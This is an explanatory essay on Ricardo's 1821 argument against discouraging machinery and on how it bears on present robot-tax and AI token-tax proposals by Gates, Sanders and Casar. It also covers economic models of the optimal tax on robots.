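# Ricardo's case against discouraging machinery, and the robot-tax debate

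## Ricardo's argument in 1821

David Ricardo (1772–1823), a British economist and member of Parliament, thought workers were often right to believe that machines harmed them, but he opposed any law to keep machines out. He set out both views in "On Machinery", a chapter he added in 1821 to the third edition of his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. He opposed such a law mainly because he thought it would lead owners to take their capital abroad, which would harm workers more than the machines would.

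Discouraging machinery, as Ricardo called it, can mean any ban, restriction or tax that makes machines less attractive to employers. Proposals for such taxes range from an 1820 plan to tax power looms to Bill Gates's suggestions in 2017 and 2026. Two kinds figure in the present debate. A robot tax is a tax on owning, buying or using machines that do work people would otherwise do, or the removal of a tax break for those machines. A token tax is a tax on the use of AI models, charged per token, the unit of text providers use to measure usage. Ricardo's chapter does not discuss taxing machines in particular, but anyone who proposes such a tax has to answer his point about capital.

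### What Ricardo had believed before

Ricardo came to economics from the Stock Exchange. Cannan, in *Ricardo in Parliament*, estimates that he had a fortune of three-quarters of a million pounds and that Portarlington, the seat he took in 1819, had about twelve electors. Sraffa and Dobb (2005), in *Editor's Intro to Ricardo's Speeches in Parliament*, say that he attended constantly and spoke often for five years, until his death.

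From his first studies in political economy until the winter of 1820–21, Ricardo thought machinery was good for everybody. He reasoned that competition forces the price of a machine-made article down to its lower cost, so landlords, capitalists and workers can all buy more with the same money. If a machine quadrupled the output of stockings and people wanted only twice as many, some stocking-makers would lose their jobs. But the owner of the capital that had paid them would still want to use it, and would hire them to make something else. In December 1819, during a Commons debate on a plan by the social reformer Robert Owen, Ricardo said that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour.

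Ricardo also defended this view in private. In January 1820 the Scottish economist J. R. McCulloch wrote in the *Edinburgh Review* that the first effect of a new machine was to lower wages. Ricardo wrote to him in March to disagree, and persuaded him. A year later McCulloch published an article maintaining that no improvement in machinery could reduce the demand for labour, but within weeks Ricardo had concluded that it could.

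Piero Sraffa, who edited Ricardo's works, found no evidence of exactly when Ricardo changed his mind about machinery. Ricardo apparently still held his old opinion at the end of November 1820, and by 12 March 1821 his friend and opponent Thomas Malthus was reporting the change in a letter. Ricardo's notice announcing the new chapter is dated 26 March 1821. Some online copies, including one of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, date the chapter 1817, but that is the year of the first edition, which has no chapter on machinery.

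### The £20,000 example

By 1821, Ricardo thought he had been wrong to assume that gross and net produce always rise together. Gross produce is everything a country or a business produces in a year, including what supports the workers. Net produce is what is left for profit and rent after paying the workers and replacing worn-out capital. Landlords and capitalists live on the net produce, but Ricardo held that the demand for labour depends on the gross produce.

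To show that the two can diverge, Ricardo imagined a capitalist who farms and manufactures necessities with £20,000 of capital. Of this, £7,000 is fixed capital (buildings and implements) and £13,000 is circulating capital, which pays wages. In an ordinary year the workers produce food and necessities worth £15,000. That replaces the £13,000 and leaves a profit of £2,000, or 10 per cent of the whole capital, which the owner spends. Then for one year he has half his men build a machine while the other half carry on as usual.

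| | Ordinary year | Year of building the machine | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed capital at the start | £7,000 | £7,000 | £14,500 |
| Wages | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Food and necessaries produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |

Nobody loses a job while the men build the machine. At the end of that year the owner has a machine worth £7,500 and necessaries worth £7,500, in addition to his old buildings and tools, so he is exactly as rich as before. But he takes his usual £2,000 profit out of the necessaries, which leaves only £5,500 to pay wages. At the old rate of pay, nearly three in five of his workers lose their jobs. The machine and the remaining men then produce £7,500 a year, enough to replace the £5,500 and give him the same £2,000 profit.

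Profit can stay the same because the owner earns 10 per cent on the whole £20,000, whatever form it takes, while only the circulating part is used to hire workers. A large wage bill takes a large output to replace, so when the wage bill shrinks, a much smaller output is enough, and the owner has no reason to care about the difference. The stocking argument fails for the same reason. The capital that used to pay the dismissed workers still exists, as Ricardo had always said, but it is now a machine, which the owner cannot use to pay next year's wages.

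Ricardo thought the same would happen in any trade. If a clothier installed the machine, less cloth would come to market, but he argued that the unmet demand would not bring the workers back. Much of that demand had come from farmers who offered corn for cloth, and the clothier had wanted the corn to feed his workmen. With fewer workmen, he would want less corn, so the farmers would have less to buy cloth with.

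Ricardo added a harsher case, in which even a rise in gross produce fails to protect workers. A farmer who employs a hundred men finds that the food for fifty of them could feed horses instead, and that the horses would raise more from the land. When he replaces the fifty men with horses, produce rises but demand for labour falls, unless the farmer's income grows enough to employ the fifty as well. This is hard to reconcile with Ricardo's rule that employment follows the gross produce. In both cases, employment seems to depend on the fund that goes to maintain people.

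McCulloch was appalled, and wrote to say so on 5 June 1821. *J. R. McCulloch on the Effect of Machinery* (Ishii, 2018) traces the dispute that followed. McCulloch mainly argued that gross and net produce were irrelevant. In his view, an owner installs a machine only if it makes goods more cheaply, and cheaper goods benefit every class, since people who spend less on cotton can spend more on other things and so employ other workers.

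Ricardo agreed about the price but denied that it settled the matter. He replied on 18 June that a lower price helps people as buyers, but the machine may reduce the number of people able to buy. In his second set of figures, a manufacturer makes 10,000 yards of cloth at £2 a yard, pays out 9,000 yards' worth in wages and keeps 1,000, worth £2,000, as profit. With a machine he makes only 3,000 yards but keeps 1,500 of them. Even if the price drops to £1 10s., his profit is £2,250. Cloth is then cheaper and the manufacturer is better off, but the country has 7,000 fewer yards of it. The arithmetic works, and it answers the claim that a lower price must mean a larger output.

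Economists have disagreed about whether a competitive market would ever settle at the lower output Ricardo described. On 21 June McCulloch withdrew his charge that Ricardo had joined Malthus in fearing a general glut of goods, but he still thought output could not shrink without prices rising. He later added in his textbook that nobody would invest a fortune in an engine merely to earn the same profit as before, given how easily a change of fashion could ruin him. Ishii sees this as an early version of the criticism, later made by economists such as Knut Wicksell, that competition would not leave a country producing less than it could. Paul Samuelson, by contrast, defended Ricardo's result in 1989.

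*Ricardo on Machinery* (Freni and Salvadori, 2016) gives the most careful reconstruction of the example. For Ricardo's exact figures to hold, the economy must not be growing, buildings and tools must never wear out, and the machine must suit only land better than the worst land in use. The last condition keeps the general rate of profit at 10 per cent, because the worst land sets that rate and nothing changes there. A capitalist who considers the machine at the old prices sees an extra profit in it, and this is the motive for installing it that McCulloch could not find. Once the machine is installed, landlords take the gain in higher rent.

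These assumptions are strong, but Freni and Salvadori think they serve mainly to isolate the effect, so they do not conclude that the outcome must be rare. That seems fair, but the example shows only that profitable machinery can reduce the demand for labour, not how often it does.

### How far the harm goes

Ricardo wrote that he wished to prove only that machinery may reduce the gross produce, and that it injures workers when it does. He argued that every class gains if a machine raises output enough that the gross produce does not fall. He then gave reasons to expect milder damage than in his example.

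One of Ricardo's reasons for not discouraging machinery is that inventions arrive gradually. He had supposed a sudden discovery only to make the principle clear. In practice, he argued, new machines mostly absorb new savings and seldom divert capital already used to pay wages. Machinery therefore usually slows the growth in demand for labour and causes few outright dismissals.

Cheaper goods also make saving easier. An owner whose £2,000 buys more than it used to can live as well as before and still save some of it as new capital, which will be used to hire people. Ricardo expected these yearly savings to build up "soon" into a fund larger than the gross revenue first lost, at which point the demand for labour would be as great as ever and still rising. His argument relies heavily on "soon", but he gave no figures to support it. The loss follows from the numbers in his example, but the recovery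 depends on capitalists choosing to save their gains. Freni and Salvadori reach a similar view by starting with a growing economy, where growth absorbs the displaced workers and limits the harm to a temporary slowdown with some passing unemployment.

In a less reassuring passage of the chapter, Ricardo thought that as population grows, food becomes harder to produce and wages have to rise with its price. Machine prices do not rise in the same way, so employers put a growing share of each year's new capital into machines. He contrasted England, where food was expensive and the incentive to mechanise was strong, with America, where food was cheaper and the incentive weaker. He expected demand for labour to keep rising as capital grew, but each addition to capital would raise it by less.

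Ricardo also observed that workers have an interest in how the rich spend their money. A landlord who keeps servants employs more people than one who buys furniture, because both kinds of spending employ people to produce goods, whether furniture or the servants' food and clothing, but the first also employs the servants. He said the same of a tax of £500 that the state spends on soldiers and sailors. This implies that public spending can add to the demand for labour, a point that a supporter of machine taxes might want to use, but Ricardo did not draw that conclusion.

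Ricardo's chapter contains substantial arguments on both sides, so readers have disagreed about which side it supports. Hollander (2019), in *Ricardo on Machinery*, notes that Malthus and McCulloch thought it supported working-class opposition to machines, while John Stuart Mill and John Hicks thought it answered that opposition.

### Why the state should not discourage machinery

The policy argument takes up a single paragraph near the end of the chapter. "The employment of machinery could never be safely discouraged in a State," Ricardo wrote, and he gave his reasons in quick succession. Spelled out, they are these:

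1. Owners of capital seek the greatest net revenue they can get.
2. If the state does not let them earn it at home with machines, they will carry their capital abroad.
3. Capital that stays at home employs some labour even when its owner spends it on machines, because people have to build the machines and work them.
4. Capital that goes abroad employs no labour at home.
5. So discouraging machinery does more harm to the demand for labour than the most extensive use of machinery would.

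Ricardo makes this argument without retracting anything in the £20,000 example. He grants that machines slow the growth in demand for labour, but says that sending capital abroad is worse than investing it in machines at home. He leaves out the option workers would like best, in which capital stays at home and is still spent on wages, because he assumes that a state which discourages machines cannot have it.

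The example by itself does not support that claim about how owners behave, because profit is £2,000 with or without the machine, so the owner would have no reason to emigrate over it. The argument works only if machines are more profitable than the old methods, at least for a while. Ricardo believed they were, and wrote that whoever first used a machine would make great profits until competitors caught up.

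Ricardo's argument also depends on how much capital would leave. He wrote as if a given capital either stays or leaves, but a country can lose part of its capital. On his figures, £20,000 of capital pays £13,000 in wages at home without the machine, £5,500 with it, and nothing if it goes abroad. If a law kept the machine out and some of the capital left in response, wages at home would fall below £5,500 only after about 58 per cent of the capital had gone. Ricardo did not do this calculation, and it ignores the later savings he expected machines to bring, which would strengthen the case for them every year. Still, his conclusion requires a large outflow or a quick recovery of savings, not merely the fact that exported capital employs nobody at home. He offered no evidence here of how readily capital moves.

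Ricardo had a separate argument from trade, which would hold even if no capital left the country. Because the cost of production governs prices, a country that rejects machines while its neighbours adopt them will have more expensive goods, and will at first be unable to sell them abroad. It will have to pay for its imports in money, and as money drains away its prices will fall until foreigners buy from it again. By then it may be exchanging a commodity that took two days' labour for one that took a single day's labour abroad, when with the machine its own commodity would also have taken one day. The country then gets less for its work, though the number of people employed need not change.

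McCulloch thought none of this would undo the damage. In the letter of 5 June he warned that everyone who protested against machinery would now invoke Ricardo's authority. He had in mind the Luddites, the textile workers who had smashed machines in the previous decade. If Ricardo was right, he wrote, "the laws against the Luddites are a disgrace to the Statute book". This is a strong objection to the way Ricardo presented his change of mind but a weaker one to its logic, because Ricardo could consistently think that workers suffer from machines and that breaking or banning them would make the suffering worse. McCulloch did not discuss the paragraph about capital going abroad, and in his reply Ricardo discussed only the question of gross produce, not the Luddites.

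### The Stockport weavers' petition

Ricardo had to defend the combination in public two years later. On 30 May 1823, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, an MP named Attwood presented a petition from the hand weavers of Stockport, near Manchester. The weavers complained of very low wages and of machines taking their work, and asked Parliament to fix a minimum wage. They had good grounds for complaint. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) report that handloom weavers' real wages more than halved between 1806 and 1820.

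Most of the speakers gave the weavers little comfort. One member, Philips, said that wages were highest where employers used machinery. Another recommended a pamphlet by the journalist William Cobbett that explained the benefits of machinery. Ricardo said that Cobbett had made the use of machinery perfectly clear but that the reasoning did not altogether satisfy him, since machines threw labour onto the market without necessarily creating a matching demand for it. When Philips repeated his point about wages, Ricardo replied that they were talking about different things. He was claiming that machinery harmed "the working classes generally", by adding to the number of people looking for work, not that it harmed those employed in one particular manufacture. The two positions are compatible, because those who tend the machines may earn more while displaced workers move into other trades and lower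 wages there.

Even so, he would not tolerate any law against machinery. This time he argued that machines let British manufacturers undersell their rivals in the foreign market, and that if Britain gave up machinery, other nations certainly would not. In Hansard's report of the speech, he did not mention capital going abroad.

He instead offered the weavers advice. He said that the value of labour, like that of anything else, depended on supply and demand, and that workers could remedy their situation themselves with a little forethought and prudence. He presumably meant marrying later and having smaller families, which would in time reduce the number of people seeking work. He thought they would probably already be this prudent without the poor laws, the system of parish relief, which he blamed for making "machines" of them. His remedy could not help a weaver already out of work, since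 a smaller next generation would come too late to raise his own wages.

Attwood had said that people who lost their living to an improvement and asked the House for compensation raised a question "of great extent and difficulty". He did not support a minimum wage or share the weavers' view of machinery, but he thought it was no answer to tell the petitioners that improvements benefited the community at large, which they did not deny. Neither Ricardo nor any other speaker took up the question of compensation, and the House ordered the petition to lie on the table.

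## The case for taxing machines, from 1820 to Bill Gates

### Maxwell and the power loom

On 29 June 1820, John Maxwell moved in the Commons for a select committee on the distress of the cotton weavers. He wanted it to consider, among other questions, whether the power loom should be taxed as the weaver was. Ricardo spoke against him, nine months before announcing his chapter on machinery.

According to Hansard, Maxwell complained that hand looms and power looms competed on unequal terms. The hand loom consisted half of "animal life", by which he meant the weaver, who paid heavy taxes on food and other necessities. A power loom needed none of these things, so a manufacturer who invested in one escaped the taxes. Maxwell suspected that the power loom owed much of its advantage to this exemption. He said he did not want to do away with machinery, which had brought "incalculable benefits", but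 he thought that taxes could be lower if they fell on a wider base. He added that capital not "shut up in machinery" would go to employ people.

Ricardo's own theory gave Maxwell's argument some support. He held in the *Principles* that taxes on necessities push up wages, so employers end up paying part of those taxes. If so, an employer who replaced weavers with looms avoided a tax, as Maxwell said. Ricardo did not address this point. He told the House that government should develop industry by removing obstacles, such as restrictions on trade, and that interference would only do harm, as the poor laws had. He added that Maxwell's principles would violate the sacredness of property. It is hard to tell how much of this he aimed at the loom tax, because Maxwell had also suggested settling weavers on the land with public money and taxing foreign servants and rich people who lived abroad.

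Another member, Lockhart, warned in this debate that a tax on people who spent their British incomes abroad would lead them to take their capital away too, and that it was unlikely to return. Ricardo did not mention capital leaving the country in this debate, and nobody applied Lockhart's argument to looms until Ricardo made a similar one about machinery the following year.

Maxwell withdrew his motion. According to Hansard, he had once favoured a tax on the machines that competed most directly with human labour, but by 25 April 1823, when the House received a petition from the weavers of Manchester, he doubted it and wanted to cut taxes on labourers instead. Hansard gives no reason for the change. Like a machine tax, a tax cut for labourers would narrow the gap between the taxed weaver and the untaxed loom, but without penalising anyone who buys a loom. However, it would reduce the Treasury's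 revenue, which a machine tax would have increased.

### Gates's proposals

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, made much the same comparison two centuries later. In *Bill Gates*, a 2017 interview for the business site Quartz, Delaney asked him about a tax on installing robots in factories. Gates replied that a person who does $50,000 worth of factory work pays income tax and social security tax, and that "you'd think that we'd tax the robot at a similar level". He wanted displaced workers to care for the elderly, teach smaller classes and help children with special needs, where he saw an immense shortage of people. He argued that society would then be better off, but that it could not afford to give up the income tax from the old jobs.

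When Gates was asked how to avoid discouraging innovation, he said he was willing to discourage it somewhat. He expected machines to take over warehouse work, driving and room cleaning within 20 years, all at about the same time. He therefore thought governments should be willing to slow adoption somewhat while they found out which communities it hit hardest and which transition programmes worked. He preferred a tax to "just banning some elements of it".

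Gates returned to the subject in August 2026 with an essay, *The turbulent AI era is here*, this time proposing to tax AI tokens as well as robots. *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans* (Pringle, 2026) quotes the main passages. Employers pay payroll tax on wages, which usually funds social insurance, but they can usually deduct a robot's full cost from taxable profit in the year they buy it, a treatment known as expensing. Gates concluded that the tax system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines". The Tax Foundation, an American think tank, disputes this, arguing that firms also deduct wages in full.

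He now expected a tax to slow the move away from human labour only "a little". He wrote that it would need careful targeting to spare uses of AI that make medicine and education cheaper. The revenue would go to retraining and a stronger safety net, and should reach people whose hours or wages fall as well as those who lose their jobs.

The essay also goes beyond taxes. Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026) describes his idea of "Human Reserved" jobs, such as childcare and jury service, which society would keep for people even if machines could do them. This is close to the kind of ban he considered worse than a tax in 2017. Etzioni, in *Bill Gates has the right diagnosis but the wrong prescription*, objects that care work already has too few workers. Home care aides in the United States earn a median of $34,900 a year, and the government projects about 765,000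 openings for them every year through 2034. He argues that if only humans could do care work, it would go to the families who could outbid everyone else. That is a good objection to the ban, but it partly supports the tax, since Etzioni also thinks that raising carers' pay enough to attract displaced workers would take substantial funding.

In late September Gates proposed a simpler form of the tax. He told Ezra Klein of the New York Times that governments could define a unit of labour and treat it the same way whether a person or a machine performed it, according to The News International's *Bill Gates has a plan for AI taking human jobs* (2026). According to TechSpot's *Bill Gates says robots should pay FICA taxes* (2026), he meant that both would owe the same payroll tax. American employers and employees generally each pay 7.65 per cent of wages, so the combined tax on a $50,000 job is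 $7,650. Gates said the money could come from what companies save by not employing people.

### What legislatures have done

The European Parliament rejected a robot tax on 16 February 2017. Delaney describes it as a tax on robot owners to pay for training workers who lost their jobs. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) reports that Pasquale Tridico, a member of the Parliament, said in 2024 that Europe should tax AI but admitted he was unsure how.

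In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders' report *The Big Tech Oligarchs War Against Workers* (October 2025) covered both AI and older automation such as factory robots. The Tax Foundation says Sanders proposed ending full deductions for equipment and putting excise taxes on automating technology. He promised a bill, and the Washington Examiner's *Sanders plans ‘robot tax’ legislation to save jobs from AI* (2025) reported other senators' reactions. Republican Lindsey Graham expected it to be "dead on arrival", but fellow Republican Josh Hawley was open to discussing it.

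Sanders later proposed a different measure, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, describes it as a one-time 50 per cent tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that would give Americans shares in the companies. The tax would transfer wealth, but it would not make AI more expensive to use, so it would give employers little reason to keep workers.

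The bill closest to Gates's proposal came from Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. He introduced it in the House on 6 August 2026, a few weeks before Gates's essay. His *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) says that AI companies would pay tax on the value of the tokens they sell or their revenue from AI products, whichever is higher. A company that ran an open-weight model, which anybody can download, would pay the tax itself if it used the model to reduce workforce costs.

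According to PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary by a policy-tracking site, the rates start at 2 per cent of the market value of tokens and 3 per cent of sales, and rise once unemployment passes 5 per cent. The measure is U-4, which includes people who have stopped looking for work because they think there is none. It does not separate AI's effect from an ordinary recession's, so either could raise the tax.

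This token tax would mostly work as a tax on sales. With rates of 2 per cent on the value of tokens and 3 per cent on AI sales, the token calculation gives the larger bill only when a company's tokens are worth more than one and a half times its AI sales. That might happen if the company gave AI away or bundled it with something else.

All of the revenue would go to a new Work Protection Administration, which would give grants to states, cities, tribes, schools and non-profits to hire people for work such as childcare and building homes. In *The bill to tax A.I. tokens* (2026), MATR's repost of a New York Times interview, Casar prefers this to a basic income, which he calls dystopic. He also prefers it to relying on retraining, which he compares to "offering swimming lessons on the Titanic."

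The official record shows that the U.S. House sent the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) to the Education and Workforce Committee and the Ways and Means Committee. PRIA lists three co-sponsors, all Democrats, and no votes. The bill will lapse if it does not become law before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

Other Democrats have proposed taxing different things. Senator Mark Warner's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act* (2026) would raise money from AI infrastructure but expressly not from AI use. Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026) announced a trust fund for workers. Bramwell's *Tech Taxes Would Drive Sen. Mark Kelly’s Labor-Focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026) reports that taxes on AI and digital advertising at the largest technology companies would pay for it. In *Republicans hesitant on AI taxes, says expert*, an expert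 told Leddy that congressional Republicans have been largely quiet about new AI taxes.

### Four aims

Supporters of these taxes have at least four different aims. They may want to replace the revenue governments lose when people stop earning wages, tax people and machines alike, slow the displacement of workers, or compensate those harmed by it.

| Proposal | Replace revenue | Equal treatment | Slow displacement | Compensate losers |
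|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxwell, 1820 | Yes | Main aim | Implied | By other means |
| Plan before the European Parliament, 2017 | No | No | Not stated | Main aim |
| Gates, 2017 | Yes | Yes | Yes, for a time | Yes |
| Sanders's report, 2025 | Not stated | Yes | Yes | Yes, supporters argue |
| Casar's bill, 2026 | No | In part | Yes | Yes, with public jobs |
| Gates, 2026 | Yes | Yes | "A little" | Yes |

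Payroll taxes, the revenue at stake, are expected to bring the federal government $1.8 trillion in 2026, more than four times the $404 billion expected from corporate taxes, according to official estimates cited by Bloomberg Government. But a government could replace this money without taxing machines. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, who heads the American Action Forum, a think tank, told Bloomberg Government that an economy that uses AI will still have income and consumption to tax. Jeremy Bearer-Friend, a professor at George Washington University, replied that the money will move from workers to companies and their shareholders, and that the corporate income tax already fails to reach large multinationals. If he is right, governments need a better tax on companies, but it could still be a tax on profits rather than machines. Bearer-Friend suggests that AI companies pay their taxes in stock.

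Casar's bill would send all the money it raised to the Work Protection Administration, so it would not replace any lost revenue. It would also do little to tax machines and workers equally. If an AI service costing $5,000 a year replaced a $50,000 job, the tax on the service would be $150 at the starting rate of 3 per cent, compared with $7,650 in payroll tax on the job.

Gates's version would charge the full $7,650, if the unit of labour means the work that the person used to do. The employer would then pay $12,650 for the machine and its tax, against $53,825 for the worker's wage and the employer's half of the payroll tax. The employer would still replace the worker, and the government would keep its revenue. If the machine cost $48,000, the tax would bring the total to $55,650 and the employer would keep the worker. The government would collect payroll tax as before and nothing from the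 machine. So the same tax can save jobs where machines are only slightly cheaper than people and raise money where they are much cheaper, but it cannot do both for the same job.

Of these aims, only slowing displacement requires making machines less attractive. Lower taxes on labour, which Maxwell recommended in 1823, can bring equal treatment closer, and any tax can pay for compensation. ITEP (2026), an American tax research institute, accordingly endorses no single AI tax and treats stronger taxes on wealthy investors and large corporations as a separate option from taxes on AI's specific costs. Casar thinks the aims belong together. He told the New York Times that corporate profits may have nothing to do with AI, whereas a tax on AI raises more as companies use more of it, which is when the need for new jobs will grow. But that revenue depends on how much companies spend on AI, so if AI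 became much cheaper, they could replace more people while paying less tax.

### Critics who fear lost growth

Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, said in 2017 that Gates was "seriously astray" and that his robot tax risked being "protectionism against progress". A tariff protects some producers from cheaper imports at the expense of everyone who buys the goods, and on this view a robot tax protects some workers from cheaper machines in the same way. Robert Seamans, an economist at New York University, argued that the tax would reduce investment in robots and slow economic growth. He argued that it would also reduce hiring and wage growth where robots help workers instead of replacing them. He said he was judging by the data available in 2017.

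In his 2026 essay, quoted by Pringle, Gates answered that such critics ignore the wider value of work to individuals and society. He thinks that with so much innovation on the way, the world can afford "a little inefficiency as the price for keeping people employed". Gates thus concedes that the tax has a cost, which leaves the two sides to argue about its size. He also assumes that the jobs are worth keeping for their own sake, which is a reason to slow displacement but not to prefer a machine tax to other ways of supporting employment.

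Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which makes the chips that run most AI, disputes that there will be fewer jobs. Pringle (2026), in *‘I’m in favor of taxes,’ says Nvidia’s Jensen Huang*, reports his view that companies that become more productive hire more people because they want to grow, and that AI will create more jobs than it eliminates. He accepts that AI will disrupt many jobs and says that he favours taxes in general, but not this one. In a New York Times interview carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Gates counters that one industry could take in the workers another let go in past upheavals, but that AI will spread across the economy and leave little room for that.

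Huang's point about companies is also weaker evidence about total employment than it seems. A company that automates may well hire more people because it wins orders from its rivals, and those rivals may then dismiss workers. Ricardo drew the same distinction, between one manufacture and workers generally, in the Stockport debate. So Huang could be right about every company he has in mind and wrong about total employment, though Ricardo's reasoning doesn't show that he is wrong.

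### What counts as a robot or a token

Holtz-Eakin objects that nobody can define one robot, or one token, when software can divide and rearrange things without limit. "If you can't identify the base of a tax, you're in trouble," he told Bloomberg Government. Gates had noticed the difficulty in 2017, when he wondered aloud what to call a system that lets restaurant customers order for themselves.

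The problem for a token tax depends on how the tax works. Tom Steyer, while running for governor of California, proposed to charge a fraction of a cent on each unit of data that large AI models process. An AI company could halve that tax by making each unit twice as large. Casar's bill charges a percentage of value instead, and he told the New York Times that he added the revenue test to stop companies from gaming the definition of a token. That deals with much of Holtz-Eakin's objection, but officials would still have to decide how much of the price of a product such as an office software package is payment for AI.

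Robots are harder to tax, because companies do not sell robots' work by the unit. Using labour as the unit, as Gates suggested, avoids having to define a robot, but the tax office must then estimate how much human work a machine has replaced. That may be manageable in the year a company replaces 50 workers with a machine, but it is guesswork for a new company that never employed anyone to do the work.

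### Critics who fear foreign competition

Unlike Summers's objection, Ricardo's depends on foreign trade, because he feared that capital would go abroad. Some present-day critics reason as he did. Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation told Bloomberg Government that any excise tax on AI would hurt competitiveness as well as innovation. Three of Bray's colleagues come very close to Ricardo's argument in a warning reported in Thomson Reuters' *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. They say that plans by Warner and Senator Ron Wyden to deny data centres a faster write-off may drive investment overseas, because the plans do not reach data centres outside the United States.

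When the New York Times asked Casar whether America had to keep up with China, he said that a country with mass unemployment would not be leading the world. His answer concerns what national success means and does not address whether the tax would send AI work and investment elsewhere. If it did, American workers might lose jobs to machines abroad. An agreement by all countries to tax machines equally would largely resolve this worry, but it would do nothing to satisfy Summers.

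### Steering technology instead of slowing it

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson accept Ricardo's diagnosis but not his conclusion that the state should leave machinery alone. In *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024), which also draws on the historian E. P. Thompson, they argue that automation raises wages only when it comes with new tasks for workers or enough hiring in related industries, and workers have enough power to claim a share of the gains. They regard the direction of technology as a choice, and want policy to favour machines that make workers more useful over those that only replace them.

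A general tax on tokens does not steer AI towards helping workers rather than replacing them, because it falls equally on a hospital that uses AI to help its nurses and on one that uses it to employ fewer of them. Gates's wish to spare beneficial uses is a step towards steering. So is Casar's rule for open-weight models, which applies only where a company uses the model to reduce workforce costs. But steering according to use would be hard in practice, because the same software may help a hospital's nurses this year and let it manage with fewer of them the next.

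## What economic models say about taxing robots

A tax on machines could make a country poorer even if no capital left it, because firms would keep paying workers to do what machines could do at lower cost. Economists who study robot taxes usually begin with a theorem that Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees published in 1971.

### Production efficiency

Diamond and Mirrlees showed that, under certain conditions, a government should not tax the goods that firms use to make other goods, even if the taxes it uses instead do some damage. Under this principle, which economists call production efficiency, taxes may distort what people earn or consume but should not distort how firms produce. Firms use robots to make other goods, so under those conditions the best robot tax is zero.

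Suppose a robot tax raises warehouse workers' wages by making competing machines more expensive. If the government could subsidise warehouse wages directly and tax other people's wages to pay for it, it could drop the robot tax and leave everyone's take-home pay unchanged. Firms would then use the cheapest methods, the country would produce more, and the government could share out the extra output.

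This argument works only if the government can tax two kinds of worker at different rates even when they earn the same income, as Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro explain in *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2017, revised in 2020). Ordinary income taxes treat these workers alike, so a robot tax may achieve something that an income tax cannot.

That limit alone does not justify a robot tax. Atkinson and Stiglitz showed in 1976 that production efficiency still holds under a single income tax if one kind of worker can perfectly replace another, because a tax on machines then cannot change workers' relative wages. Naito showed in 1999 that production efficiency can fail when workers are less interchangeable. Most recent arguments for a robot tax build on Naito's exception.

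### A tax that ends when today's workers retire

In Rebelo and colleagues' model, robots replace routine workers and make non-routine workers more productive. The government can see what people earn, but not which kind of worker they are or how many hours they work. If it is generous to people on a routine worker's income, better-paid non-routine workers can cut their hours, earn that income and collect the same support. A robot tax narrows the wage gap, so non-routine workers would have to work longer to earn a routine worker's income and would gain less from cutting their hours. The government can then be more generous to people on that income.

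The first small amount of tax is almost free. In the simplest version of the model, a firm can give a task either to a robot or to a routine worker, so the routine wage equals the cost of a robot including tax:

routine wage = (1 + tax rate) × cost of making a robot

A 1 per cent tax on robots raises routine wages by 1 per cent. If everyone's hours stay the same, the paper's formulas imply that this tax costs the country about 0.01 per cent of what non-routine workers would earn without it. A 10 per cent tax raises routine wages ten times as much but costs about 0.9 per cent, more than eighty times as much. Because the cost grows so much faster than the wage gain, the best rate is above zero but low.

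In the fuller model, the robot tax should be temporary because people choose an occupation before they start work and cannot change it later. The government uses the tax to help older routine workers, who are already committed to their occupation. Generous treatment of future routine workers would discourage young people from learning non-routine skills, so the best plan gives those workers less. Non-routine workers then have no reason to imitate them. The tax is no longer needed once the older generation retires.

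| Best robot tax in the decade beginning | 2018 | 2028 | 2038 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If robot costs fall at their estimated past pace | 5.1% | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| If robot costs fall as fast as computer prices did from 1995 to 2015 | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Faster progress makes the tax slightly higher at first but ends it sooner. When robots are very cheap, discouraging their use wastes more output. It also makes less sense for routine workers to work long hours, so supporting their wages achieves less.

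The overall gain to society is equivalent to a 0.21 per cent rise in consumption. Routine workers already in the labour force gain up to 2.2 per cent and their non-routine contemporaries lose about as much, so the tax mostly moves income from non-routine to routine workers. The plan also depends on a promise not to tax robots again, which governments would find hard to keep. In 2048 there would again be routine workers too old to change occupation, and a government that cared about them would want to bring back the tax. If young people expected that, fewer would learn non-routine skills.

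Gates's argument about lost revenue plays no part here, because automation in this model raises output and total tax revenue.

### A tax that offsets wage inequality

Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, estimate a tax on robots without modelling which tasks robots take over. Their estimate depends mainly on how an extra robot changes wages at each level of the pay scale, what income tax rates people face, and how much they change their hours when pay changes.

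Their argument starts with a firm that buys one more robot, which widens the gaps between high and low wages. The government then adjusts the income tax so that people at every wage level are as well off as before. People then work less, and income tax revenue falls. The firm ignores this loss when it buys the robot, so the robot tax charges the firm for it, much as a pollution tax charges a factory for its smoke. Because no one ends up better or worse off, the tax can be calculated without deciding how much inequality matters. The calculation depends only on relative wages, so if robots lowered all wages by the same percentage, the best tax would be zero.

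Costinot and Werning used Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates of how industrial robots affected wages in American local labour markets between 1990 and 2007. Their main result is a tax of 4.28 per cent, and other assumptions give between 3.78 and 6.42 per cent. An earlier draft (Costinot and Werning 2018) gave a range of 1 to 3.7 per cent, and *Should we tax robots?* (Dizikes 2022) reports that same range for the published paper. The exact figure is evidently uncertain, but every version is below 7 per cent.

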